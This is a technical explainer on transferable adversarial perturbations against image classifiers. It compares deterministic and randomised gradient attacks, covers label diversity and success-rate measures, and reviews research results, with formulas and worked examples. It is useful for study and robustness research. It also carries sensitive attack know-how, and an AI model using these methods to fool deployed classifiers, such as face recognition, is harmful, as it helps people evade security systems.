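# Deterministic and stochastic adversarial perturbations: does variety in the wrong labels help an attack succeed on unseen models?

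## What is a transferable perturbation, and what makes an attack deterministic or stochastic?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong label. Most research on the subject uses neural networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The network computes a probability for each class from the pixel values and chooses the most probable class as its label. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and faintly perturbed copies of a photograph of a washing machine and pointed a phone running an image classifier at them. They had made the perturbations without access to the phone app's model, but the app still mislabelled the perturbed prints, while it labelled the clean one "washer".

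Real attackers are usually in that position, since they can seldom inspect somebody else's classifier. They instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they can inspect. The unseen model, which many papers call the target or victim model, is one the attacker could not inspect or query while making the perturbation. A perturbation transfers when it is made on a surrogate and succeeds on an unseen model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred methods for improving transfer. One proposal is to make the perturbations more varied.

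### The attacker's problem

The clean image is x, its true label is y, and the perturbed image is x′. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 16 steps, written as 16/255.

To measure how wrong a model is, attackers borrow the loss from its training, usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. At a probability of 90% the loss is about 0.1, and at 1% it is about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. With s for the surrogate model and L for the loss, the attacker's objective is:

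maximise L(s(x′), y), subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) include a second constraint, that each pixel must stay within its legal range. This limits how much an attack can darken very dark pixels or brighten very bright ones.

This objective describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds when the model gives any label but the true one. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested both kinds on five ImageNet networks with 100 images in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Untargeted perturbations transferred well. When they were made on one network by direct optimisation, a second network correctly classified only 5% to 39% of the images, depending on the pair, though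 the distortion was heavy (around 23 pixel steps on average). Targeted perturbations made on a single network almost never led another network to give the intended label. The wrong label an attacker sees on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to the label an unseen model will give.

### The iterative sign-gradient attack

No formula gives the best x′ directly, so attackers climb towards it. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per pixel: how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε on every pixel, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the leap with many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They named this the basic iterative method; it also goes by the name I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM, as the review *Adversarial Examples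 in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The update is:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(s(xₜ), y) ) )

Here t is the step number, ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its clean value and within the range 0 to 255.

Take three pixels of an image, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, and suppose that four steps have already happened. The numbers are invented, and this is the fifth step:

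| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 100 | 254 | 37 |
| Value after four steps | 104 | 255 | 29 |
| Gradient at that point | +0.03 | +0.40 | −0.001 |
| Value after adding α · sign | 106 | 257 | 27 |
| Value after clipping | 106 | 255 | 29 |

Pixel 1 can move because its budget runs up to 108. Pixel 2 reaches the top of the pixel range. Pixel 3 had already used its whole budget (37 − 8 = 29), so clipping undoes the step. The gradient at pixel 2 is 400 times the size of the gradient at pixel 3, but both pixels get a step of 2 before clipping because the sign function keeps only the gradient's sign.

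Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses ten steps of 1.6 with a budget of 16, so a pixel that moves the same way at every step just reaches the limit. For any number of steps, repeating the attack gives the same result, because it starts from the clean image, the weights stay fixed, and nothing in the update is random. The fixed start matters as much as the gradient. Projected gradient descent, which the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) presents as essentially this method restarted from many points around the image, can finish in different places.

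### Measuring transfer

Wang and colleagues ran I-FGSM on 1,000 images with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the surrogate. The attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of the images. The same perturbed images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and ViT, a vision transformer with quite a different architecture, 7.5% of the time. The one-step method fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of the images, but it did better than I-FGSM on the other two models, with 54.6% on VGG-16 and 11.9% on ViT. Researchers usually describe I-FGSM's weaker transfer as overfitting, by analogy with a model that has memorised its training data: the extra steps exploit quirks of the surrogate that other networks don't share.

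These percentages are attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that a model labels wrongly, whichever wrong label it gives:

attack success rate = (number of perturbed images with f(x′) ≠ y) ÷ (number of attacked images)

where f is the model under attack, surrogate or unseen. The fooling rate is a different measure. It comes from research on universal perturbations, single perturbations that fool a model on most images they are added to, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as the share of images whose predicted label changes. The comparison is with the model's own label for the clean image, and the true label plays no part.

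The two rates can differ on images that the model mislabels before any perturbation. Suppose a model labels a clean photograph of a teapot "coffeepot". If the perturbation leaves that label unchanged, the image counts towards the attack success rate, because the label is wrong, but not towards the fooling rate. If the perturbation changes the label to "teapot", the image counts towards the fooling rate but not the success rate. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing only images that all their models labelled correctly, for which the two rates are equal.

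Papers define "fooling rate" in different ways. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the fraction, among perturbed images that fool the surrogate, that also fool the unseen model. If 800 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate and 400 of those also fool the unseen model, the fooling rate is 50%, but the attack success rate over all 1,000 images could be as low as 40%.

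### Randomness, variety and wrong labels

A deterministic attack always returns the same perturbation for the same image and surrogate model. A stochastic attack draws its perturbation from a distribution, so repeated runs on one image can produce different perturbations. For example, I-FGSM is deterministic when it starts from the clean image. A generator that turns a latent code (a vector of random numbers) into a perturbation is stochastic unless it ignores the code.

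That proviso is needed because randomness in the search guarantees little about the resulting perturbations. The Diverse Inputs Method, which Gu and colleagues describe, is a gradient attack that resizes and pads the image at random, with some fixed probability, before each gradient calculation. Its search is random, but whether two runs on the same image produce noticeably different perturbations has to be tested, and the answer depends on how difference is measured. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of the images from which their algorithm builds a universal perturbation and got five perturbations whose normalised inner products never exceeded 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. They called the results diverse, while acknowledging that all five showed a similar pattern. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, judged perturbations from the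 same algorithm very similar to each other. Both descriptions can be accurate, since perturbations with the same general texture may hardly overlap pixel by pixel.

Different perturbations do not always produce different labels. Two patterns can differ at every pixel and still both make a network label a teapot as a coffeepot. Label diversity is the number of different wrong labels that repeated draws produce for one image. Mopuri and colleagues give an example using NAG, their generator of universal perturbations. They added four randomly drawn perturbations to one photograph, and GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave four different wrong labels. Because this is a single photograph that they chose themselves, it shows that label diversity can occur but not how common it is.

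Their main measurement is label spread, the number of labels that a model's predictions cover across many perturbed images. They perturbed 50,000 images and counted how many labels made up 95% of the VGG-F network's predictions. The count was 257 for their generator and 173 for the older universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

A high label spread does not imply a high label diversity. A deterministic attack produces one perturbation per image, so its label diversity on a given model cannot exceed one. Its label spread may still be in the hundreds, because the images differ. Conversely, an attack that pushed every image towards the same four labels, a different one on each draw, would have a label diversity of four for each image but a label spread of only about four.

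The next table shows four draws of a stochastic attack on one invented photograph of a teapot. The attacker made all four perturbations using the surrogate.

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Successful draws | Label diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | vase | piggy bank | bucket | coffeepot | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Unseen model A | coffeepot | coffeepot | coffeepot | coffeepot | 4 of 4 | 1 |
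| Unseen model B | teapot | vase | teapot | pitcher | 2 of 4 | 2 |

Label diversity depends on both the attack and the model. The same four perturbations have a label diversity of 4, 1 and 2 on the three models, and the model with the lowest value is one of the two that the attack fools every time. With several draws per image, the success rate also depends on how successes are counted. On model B, it is 50% when averaged over draws and 100% if one successful draw out of four is enough. Mopuri and colleagues report averages over 100 perturbations on the model they trained against and over 10 on the others.

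Replacing every "coffeepot" in the row for model A with four different wrong labels would not change its success rate, because the formula tests only whether the label differs from y. Label diversity can therefore raise the success rate only indirectly, through something else that changes with it. For example, training a generator to produce varied effects might steer it away from quirks of the surrogate and towards features that many networks rely on. The varied labels would then accompany the improvement without causing it.

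The wrong labels in successful transfers are often similar to the correct ones. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 perturbed images that had transferred between seven networks. In 71% of cases the wrong label was already among the five likeliest for the clean image, and about 85% of the perturbed dog images were classified as another kind of dog. The perturbation budget was 38/255, more than twice the usual one, so weak perturbations do not explain this. They doubt that a swap between two brown dog breeds should count as an adversarial success, but the attack success rate counts it the same as a change from a dog to an airliner.

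### The claim in dispute

Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022), in *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that gradient-based attacks overfit to the surrogate because they are deterministic. At each step, they say, such an attack moves the perturbation only in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, without exploring alternatives, and gets stuck in a poor local optimum, meaning a perturbation that no small change improves on the surrogate, even though others within the budget would work much better on other models. Their Attentive-Diversity Attack instead trains a generator, which takes the image and a latent code, to disturb the image's important features in different ways for different codes. In one example, its perturbations of a single photograph produce wrong labels as varied as "spider web", "wool" and "peacock".

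Kim and colleagues claim that these perturbations fool unseen models more often because the perturbations are varied. If so, adding variety, up to some point, while keeping the rest of the method fixed should raise an attack's success on unseen models. In their account, the variety is in the features that the perturbations disturb. A stronger version of the claim places it in the wrong labels themselves.

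## Do gradient-based attacks really find only one perturbation per image?

Kim and colleagues base their argument on how a gradient-based attack takes a step. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most α. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times change. That sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign, so there is one best step, which I-FGSM takes. Repeating such steps from the clean image leads towards a single local maximum of the surrogate's loss, which Kim and colleagues describe as a poor local optimum. They illustrate the argument with a schematic drawing of class boundaries rather than a measurement.

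The argument bundles three claims:

1. The attack returns the same perturbation on every run.
2. Only one local maximum is within its reach.
3. That maximum transfers badly.

An attack could return the same perturbation every time and still transfer well to unseen models, or it could reach thousands of maxima that all transfer badly.

### Attacks that already use random numbers

I-FGSM returns the same perturbation on every run, but a different starting point is enough to change that. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents an attack whose steps are all deterministic, then adds random restarts. Each new run begins at a random point, half as far from the original image as the best adversarial example found so far. The paper notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because restarts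 explore more of the search space.

Momentum changes the search without making it random. The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total's sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(s(xₜ), y) / ‖∇L(s(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Here μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients of all steps on the same scale. Momentum damps sudden reversals. With μ = 1, for example, a pixel whose gradient has pointed up for six steps keeps moving up when the seventh gradient points down with similar strength. Two runs that start from the clean image still give identical results.

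The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image, drawing new random numbers at every step. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced the method to reduce overfitting. When the probability of a transformation is zero, DIM is identical to I-FGSM. In the paper's experiments, resizing and padding the image transferred better than rotating or flipping it.

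Variance tuning uses randomness in another way. At each step the attack samples points around the current image, computes the gradient at each, and measures how far their average lies from the gradient at the image itself:

V(x) = (average of ∇L over random neighbours of x) − ∇L at x

VMI-FGSM, the momentum method with this addition, replaces ∇L in the momentum formula with ∇L + V. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, both terms are computed at the same point, so ∇L cancels and only the neighbourhood average remains. The original algorithm in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) takes V from the neighbourhood of the previous point, so the cancellation is only approximate.

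Suppose a pixel's gradient at the current image is −0.2, so I-FGSM would darken it. At four random neighbours the gradient is +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.5, which averages +0.2. V is the difference between this average and the original gradient, or 0.4. Adding V to the original gradient gives a tuned gradient of +0.2, so the attack brightens the pixel, ignoring momentum. The original negative gradient may have been specific to the surrogate.

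The attack uses the random neighbours to estimate an average. With sixteen neighbours, the estimate has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single draw, and with infinitely many the attack would be deterministic again. DIM draws only one transformation per step, but when combined with momentum it also accumulates gradients over many random versions of the image. In both methods the randomness smooths the search. Neither includes a term that rewards two runs for ending in different places or producing different wrong labels.

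Kim and colleagues compared their generator with five attacks: MI-FGSM, DIM, VMI-FGSM and two that disturb a network's internal features, TAP and FIA. At least three of the five use random numbers. FIA, for example, averages gradients over randomly masked copies of the image, according to Wang and colleagues. Yet Kim and colleagues group all of these with the deterministic methods, a few sentences after mentioning DIM's random transformations. They also call FIA's output deterministic, citing a plot in which the features of its perturbed images form a dense cluster. But a dense cluster indicates low variety, which a stochastic attack can also have.

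Taken literally, the claim of identical output is true of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM but false of DIM and VMI-FGSM. The paper also makes a more defensible claim, that random changes to the input vary the disturbed features only as a by-product. That claim depends on how far apart the runs of a randomised attack end up.

### Where repeated runs end

Mopuri and colleagues give the most direct support for the idea that different runs end close together. They report that two methods for making universal perturbations produce very similar perturbations on every run, even when the order of the training images or the starting point changes. As evidence, they show several perturbations from the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues side by side, but they give no distances. The low pixel overlap between such perturbations, mentioned earlier, is evidence against this idea.

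*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) found that universal perturbations that push images towards a chosen class looked alike even when they were generated from different starting points. Adding a penalty meant to make the perturbations' internal representations perpendicular mostly rearranged the same motifs. The paper therefore questions whether pixel overlap is the right measure of similarity. It also reports that universal perturbations keep working when they are shifted across the image, so a shifted pattern can have almost no pixel overlap with the original and still affect the network in the same way.

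Changing the attack's goal produced visibly different perturbations, which changing the starting point had not done. The experimenters trained a network on finer labels and aimed one perturbation at each of six kinds of bird. One pattern contained the outline of a chicken, and another the neck of an ostrich.

However, universal perturbations are weak evidence about attacks on single images. One pattern has to work on thousands of photographs, which rules out most of the perturbations that would work on any one of them. The 2021 paper trained networks on perturbed images from ten classes, with each image labelled as the wrong class that its perturbation targeted. A network trained on individually made perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for one trained on universal perturbations and 10% for guessing. Individual perturbations evidently carry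 much more information about the classes than universal ones.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, searched directly for the loss maxima around single images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from random points within the perturbation budget. For each of five images, they did this 100,000 times, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising.

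The runs ended in many places. The distances between the maxima were close to those between random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90°, as is normal for unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To check that these were separate maxima, Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between them. The loss was highest at the two ends and dipped in the middle, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. This contradicts the claim that gradient climbing can reach only one maximum, at least on these small images.

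They also found that the maxima had nearly equal losses. None of the 100,000 restarts produced an outlier, whether the network had ordinary training or adversarial training, which uses perturbed images to teach a network to resist them. So the maximum that a fixed-start attack finds is unlikely to have an unusually low loss on the surrogate. It may still transfer worse than others, but comparing losses on the surrogate can't show whether it does. The objection about pixel overlap also applies here, since two perturbations at right angles might still exploit the same weakness.

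### Counting independent directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) provide some of the missing evidence on transfer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They asked how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of one image fool a network, and how many of those also fool a second network. They limited the perturbation's total length ε (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) instead of the change at each pixel.

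Their method starts from the gradient g. A perturbation of full length along g raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. If a smaller rise, γ, is enough to change the label, a perturbation needs to achieve only the fraction α = γ / (ε‖g‖) of the possible rise, so it may point well away from the gradient. (This α is a fraction, not the step size above.) Tramèr and colleagues prove that the largest number of perpendicular directions that achieve this is

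k = min( ⌊1/α²⌋, d )

where d is the number of pixels and the half-brackets mean rounding down. A cube helps to see why. Its edges are perpendicular to one another, yet all make the same angle with its long diagonal. In k dimensions the cosine of that angle is 1/√k, so with the gradient along the diagonal, each edge achieves 1/√k of the possible rise. If a fifth of the rise is enough, there is room for 25 directions.

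The experiments used MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and limited each perturbation to a length of 5. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel by about 0.18, which is easily visible.

| Networks | Perpendicular directions that fool the surrogate (average) | Directions that also fool the other network (average) | Share that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
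| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 56% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 15% |

The shares in the last column are simple divisions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a similar search on Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, with up to 100 directions for each of 500 images. For 30% of the images, the search found more than 50 perpendicular directions that fooled the network. These figures measure success only on the attacked network.

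There are many independent ways to fool a network, but on the convolutional networks most of them did not transfer. This supports part of Kim and colleagues' argument, because it shows that it matters which perturbation the attacker ends up with. It is less clear that drawing one at random helps. Tramèr and colleagues also sampled random mixtures of the directions they had found. On the convolutional networks, these misled the second network 63% of the time, while a single step along the gradient had a transfer rate of 68%. The two figures may count successes differently, but there is no sign that the random mixtures did better.

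### Output Diversified Sampling

A perturbation can vary in its pixels without varying in its effect on the network. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, designed a method around this distinction, Output Diversified Sampling (ODS). It works with a network's logits, the raw class scores that the network later converts to probabilities. For each run the attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and computes

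v(x, f, w) = ∇ₓ( w · f(x) ) / ‖∇ₓ( w · f(x) )‖₂

where w is the list of weights and f(x), in this formula, the list of logits. The expression w · f(x) is a weighted sum of the scores. Its gradient shows how to change the pixels so that scores with positive weights rise and scores with negative weights fall, and the division sets its length to 1.

In a network with the classes teapot, vase and dog, the randomly drawn weights (−0.8, +0.9, +0.1) mainly push the teapot score down and the vase score up. Another draw, (−0.2, −0.7, +0.6), pushes towards "dog". The weights are drawn without using the true label, so some draws will reinforce the correct label.

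For an attack on a model that the attacker can inspect, Tashiro and colleagues use ODS to choose starting points:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + η · sign( v(xₖ, f, w) ) )

They usually take two such steps, each as large as the whole budget, and then run PGD from there with its ordinary loss. Each restart uses new weights.

They measured how far apart the starting points were in the outputs of an adversarially trained network, using ten runs on each of 100 CIFAR-10 images.

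| How the starting points arise | Mean distance between outputs |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 0.38 |
| Two steps of PGD from random noise | 0.43 |
| Two steps of ODS | 6.41 |

Random noise therefore gives starting points that differ in their pixels but hardly at all in the network's outputs. That supports Kim and colleagues, although adversarial training teaches a network to give stable outputs for nearby images, which probably keeps the first figure low. The 0.43 is weak evidence about where a full attack ends, because it comes from runs of only two steps. Tashiro and colleagues did run full 20-step attacks on one image, 100 times with each kind of start, and the final losses varied more after ODS than after random noise.

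The extra variety also made restarts more effective. On six published defences, twenty restarts from random noise lowered the model's accuracy by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points compared with a single run. Restarts from ODS points lowered it further, by 0.8 to 17 points. But the first ODS restart was sometimes worse than an ordinary one, because a random direction in the outputs isn't always useful and can lead to a local optimum. So the benefit depended on making several attempts. This is some evidence against the view that variety keeps an attack out of poor optima.

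ODS also works when the perturbations are computed on a surrogate model. Tashiro and colleagues computed them on VGG-19 and tested them on ResNet-50, both ImageNet networks. The average distance between ResNet-50's outputs was 0.79, compared with 0.07 for random noise of the same size. The variety disappeared when they replaced the surrogate with a network that had random weights. Random noise is a weak baseline, but the result shows that variety in outputs can carry over from one model to another.

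They use this in attacks that query the model. One of these, SimBA, adds or subtracts a small step along a direction and keeps the change if the model's scores show that the loss has risen. Its standard directions come from a fixed set of wave patterns. On 300 images, replacing these with ODS directions cut the average number of queries from 909 to 242 for untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 for targeted ones. The ODS version used four surrogates and the original used none, so part of the saving may come from having surrogates. Comparing ODS with P-RGF is fairer because P-RGF also uses a surrogate. With one surrogate each and a limit on the perturbation's total length, ODS needed 133 queries for untargeted attacks and P-RGF needed 211. For targeted attacks, ODS needed 1,043 and P-RGF needed 2,296.

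An attacker who sends hundreds of queries to a model is not attacking an unseen model. The savings show that varied directions make a guided search faster, because the attacker can use the model's answers to choose which directions to keep. Without those answers, the attacker cannot tell which of the varied perturbations will work. ODS is also evidence that gradient methods can find more than one perturbation per image, since every step it takes is a gradient step and the variety comes from random weights, with no generator to train.

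### Is determinism the cause of weak transfer?

I-FGSM does transfer badly. Comparing it with other gradient-based attacks can help test whether its determinism is the reason, and the benchmark of Wang and colleagues offers several such comparisons. The table below gives attack success rates in per cent, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last three attacks build on the momentum method.

| Attack | Random numbers? | Surrogate (ResNet-50) | Average of all 13 models | Average of the 12 unseen models | ViT |
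|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | no | 49.2 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | no | 99.6 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | no | 99.9 | 38.3 | 33.1 | 14.5 |
| DIM | yes | 98.7 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 27.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | yes | 99.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| EMI-FGSM | no | 100.0 | 54.7 | 50.9 | 25.2 |

Wang and colleagues' published averages include the surrogate, on which every attack except the one-step method scores close to 100%. The averages over the twelve unseen models (three convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences) can be calculated from the models' individual figures.

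Variance tuning raises the momentum method's published average from 38.3% to 52.7%, and its success on ViT from 14.5% to 31.9%. This gain is weaker evidence for randomness than it looks, because the deterministic attacks in the table also differ widely. One-step FGSM beats I-FGSM on all twelve unseen models, and adding momentum, which involves no random numbers, raises the average on unseen models from 21.7% to 33.1%.

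EMI-FGSM allows a closer comparison because, like variance tuning, it averages gradients at several points around the current image. It spaces those points evenly along the direction of the previous step's gradient instead of drawing them at random. Its average on unseen models is 50.9%, slightly above the 48.8% of VMI-FGSM, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging, which does not require random points. Random points may still have an advantage on models that differ more from the surrogate, since VMI-FGSM does better on three of the four transformers, while EMI-FGSM does better on all three convolutional networks. This comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness, because the two attacks also differ in where they place their points.

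Randomness can also make transfer worse. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that random resizing and padding, which usually improve transfer, reduce it when the surrogate has been adversarially trained. Resizing causes most of the harm. This suggests that randomness alone is not enough to improve transfer, since its effect depends on how the surrogate was trained.

Wang and colleagues point to flatness as a more likely explanation. At a flat maximum, the loss stays high when the perturbed image changes a little, while at a sharp one it drops quickly. An unseen model has a somewhat different loss surface, so a perturbation that depends on a narrow peak on the surrogate's surface may miss the corresponding peak on the other model. Averaging over neighbours steers the search away from such peaks. MEF, the best gradient-based attack in the benchmark, explicitly seeks flat regions by sampling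 the neighbourhood for its worst points. It averages 77.5% over all thirteen models and reaches 68.4% on ViT. If flatness is the explanation, Kim and colleagues are right that I-FGSM ends at a maximum that transfers poorly, but the remedy is to find a better maximum, and a single perturbation per image may be enough.

The same benchmark includes ANDA, a gradient-based attack that models a distribution of perturbations for each image, estimated from the course of the gradient ascent. Its average success rate is 62.4%, well above VMI-FGSM and well below MEF. The benchmark does not measure variety, so this score does not show whether varied perturbations helped.

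None of this tests Kim and colleagues' proposal to seek variety in the disturbed features on purpose. Their own comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that variety either, because none of their five baselines is a gradient-based attack that deliberately aims for varied outputs, such as one that starts from ODS points. If their generator outperforms those baselines, the reason could be the variety, the generator or the features it attacks.

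## When could randomness help against a model the attacker has not seen?

Drawing a perturbation at random cannot, by itself, raise the success of a single attempt. Suppose the attacker has one attempt at one image, and the unseen model comes from a population whose make-up does not depend on the attack. Let S(δ) be the share of that population that the perturbation δ fools. A stochastic attack draws δ from a distribution q, so its expected success is an average over the draws:

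expected success = Σ q(δ) · S(δ) ≤ max S(δ)

The sum and the maximum run over the perturbations the attack can produce. If four equally likely perturbations fool 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% of the models, the stochastic attack succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who always used the first perturbation would succeed 80% of the time.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues prove a general form of this limit in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). Against a fixed classifier, or a fixed random mixture of classifiers, an attacker who can randomise can do no better than one who gives each image a single perturbation. This result applies to a population of unseen models because such a population is a fixed random mixture of classifiers.

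The limit implies that at least one code, used for every image, does at least as well as a generator does on average when it draws a fresh code for each attack. The attacker still has to find the best perturbation, and can't measure S without access to the unseen models. The limit doesn't imply that I-FGSM does better than a generator, because the best perturbation may be one that only the generator produces.

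Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, train robust networks by learning a distribution of perturbations around each image. The same inequality means that if the training objective is expected loss alone, the best distribution shrinks to a single point, the perturbation with the highest loss. They therefore add to the objective a multiple of the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Over 100 test images, the learned perturbations were on average 1.95 apart, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Their attack power was similar to PGD's, so the extra variety brought no clear gain in success, although this test used models that the attacker could inspect.

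Randomness could still help indirectly by improving the search during training, making repeated attempts more effective, or protecting the attacker against the worst case.

### A better search during training

A random search can produce a better perturbation that is not itself random. DIM, for example, resizes the input at random to smooth the gradients, but each run returns one perturbation.

A diversity loss, a training term that rewards different effects from different codes, could help the search for a generator's weights. If it steers training away from quirks of the surrogate, as suggested earlier, the final weights could give better perturbations for most codes. The attacker could then fix the code after training and keep the gain. Kim and colleagues would need such an effect to explain a higher success rate from a single attempt.

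The diversity loss could also make the attack less effective, because it competes with the loss that rewards fooling the surrogate. In the example above, an attack that produced only the first two perturbations would succeed 75% of the time. Adding the other two for variety lowers the success rate to 60%.

### Several attempts

An attacker may be able to submit several perturbed versions of an image and need only one to work. If each draw succeeds with probability p and the draws fail independently, the chance that at least one of k draws succeeds is

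1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each draw succeeds with probability p = 70%, the chance that at least one of three independent draws succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. If the three draws always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 70%. Partial overlap gives a chance in between. For example, it is 80.5% for two draws whose failures have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 91% for two independent draws.

Draws that fail on different models can also do better together than independent draws. The next table compares two hypothetical attacks on a photograph of a teapot, tested on ten unseen models. Every draw fools seven of the ten.

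| | Draw 1 fails on | Draw 2 fails on | Draw 3 fails on | Wrong labels from the three draws | Models fooled at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | models 1, 2, 3 | models 1, 2, 3 | models 1, 2, 3 | vase, bucket, pitcher | 7 of 10 |
| Attack B | models 1, 2, 3 | models 4, 5, 6 | models 7, 8, 9 | coffeepot every time | 10 of 10 |

Attack A has the higher label diversity, but its second and third draws add nothing. Different wrong labels are at best a sign that the perturbations exploit different weaknesses and so might fail on different models. Labels on the surrogate are an even weaker sign, because intended labels rarely transfer to other models, even with the heavier distortion that Liu and colleagues tried.

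Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured how much success varies among different perturbations of the same image. They trained a surrogate on MNIST and made 100 perturbations of each of 1,000 digit images. They then tested all 100,000 on 100 other networks with the same architecture and training data as the surrogate but different random initial weights. The share of these networks that a perturbation fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the perturbations. Among perturbations of the same image, the standard deviation averaged only 0.02.

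Some images are easier to attack than others, and another random draw does not make a hard image easier. Extra attempts therefore help less than the simple formula suggests, because it assumes the same success rate for every image. Suppose each draw succeeds 88% of the time on half the images and 52% on the other half, which gives an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 0.18. At least one of three independent draws then succeeds 94.4% of the time, compared with 97.3% if the rate were 70% on every image.

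That loss is small. Overlapping failures could cause a much larger one, but these standard deviations do not measure overlap. Two perturbations that each fool 70 of the 100 networks might fail on the same 30 or on different ones. Katzir and Elovici also used an attack that leaves the perturbed image very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and they did not try to make the perturbations exploit different weaknesses. A generator trained for variety might behave differently.

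Even when several attempts help, the benefit comes from variety, which the attacker can get without randomness. A fixed list of three perturbations that fail on different models works as well as three random draws that do the same. Random codes are just a convenient way to produce such a list.

Repeated attempts suit attackers who lose little when an attempt fails. In Katzir and Elovici's example, someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system would find even a 20% risk of detection too high. If attackers who can tolerate failure can also see the model's answers, they can use them to guide the search, which is how Tashiro and colleagues saved queries.

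### The worst case

Suppose there are two models, A and B, and two perturbations. Perturbation 1 fools only A, and perturbation 2 fools only B.

| Attacker's choice | Success on model A | Success on model B | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always perturbation 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always perturbation 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each with probability ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If the attacker uses perturbation 1 with probability r, the success rate is r on model A and 1 − r on model B. The guaranteed success rate is the smaller of the two, which is highest at r = ½.

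This is consistent with the limit for a fixed population. If half the unseen models are of type A and half of type B, all three choices succeed half the time on average. The mixture is better only when the choice of model can depend on the attacker's strategy, or when the attacker needs a guarantee that holds for every model. A defender who knows that the attacker always uses perturbation 1 will deploy model B, but gains nothing from knowing that the attacker flips a coin. Meunier and colleagues draw the same conclusion for an attacker who must commit to a strategy before seeing the classifier.

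Randomness also helps only if no single perturbation fools both models. If one did, the attacker could use it every time and be sure to succeed.

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, applied this reasoning to real networks. Their algorithm starts by giving several classifiers equal weight and looks for the single perturbation that works best against the weighted set. It then lowers the weight of the classifiers that this perturbation fooled, so that the next search focuses on those it did not fool. After 30 rounds, the attack picks one round's perturbation at random, with equal probability for each round.

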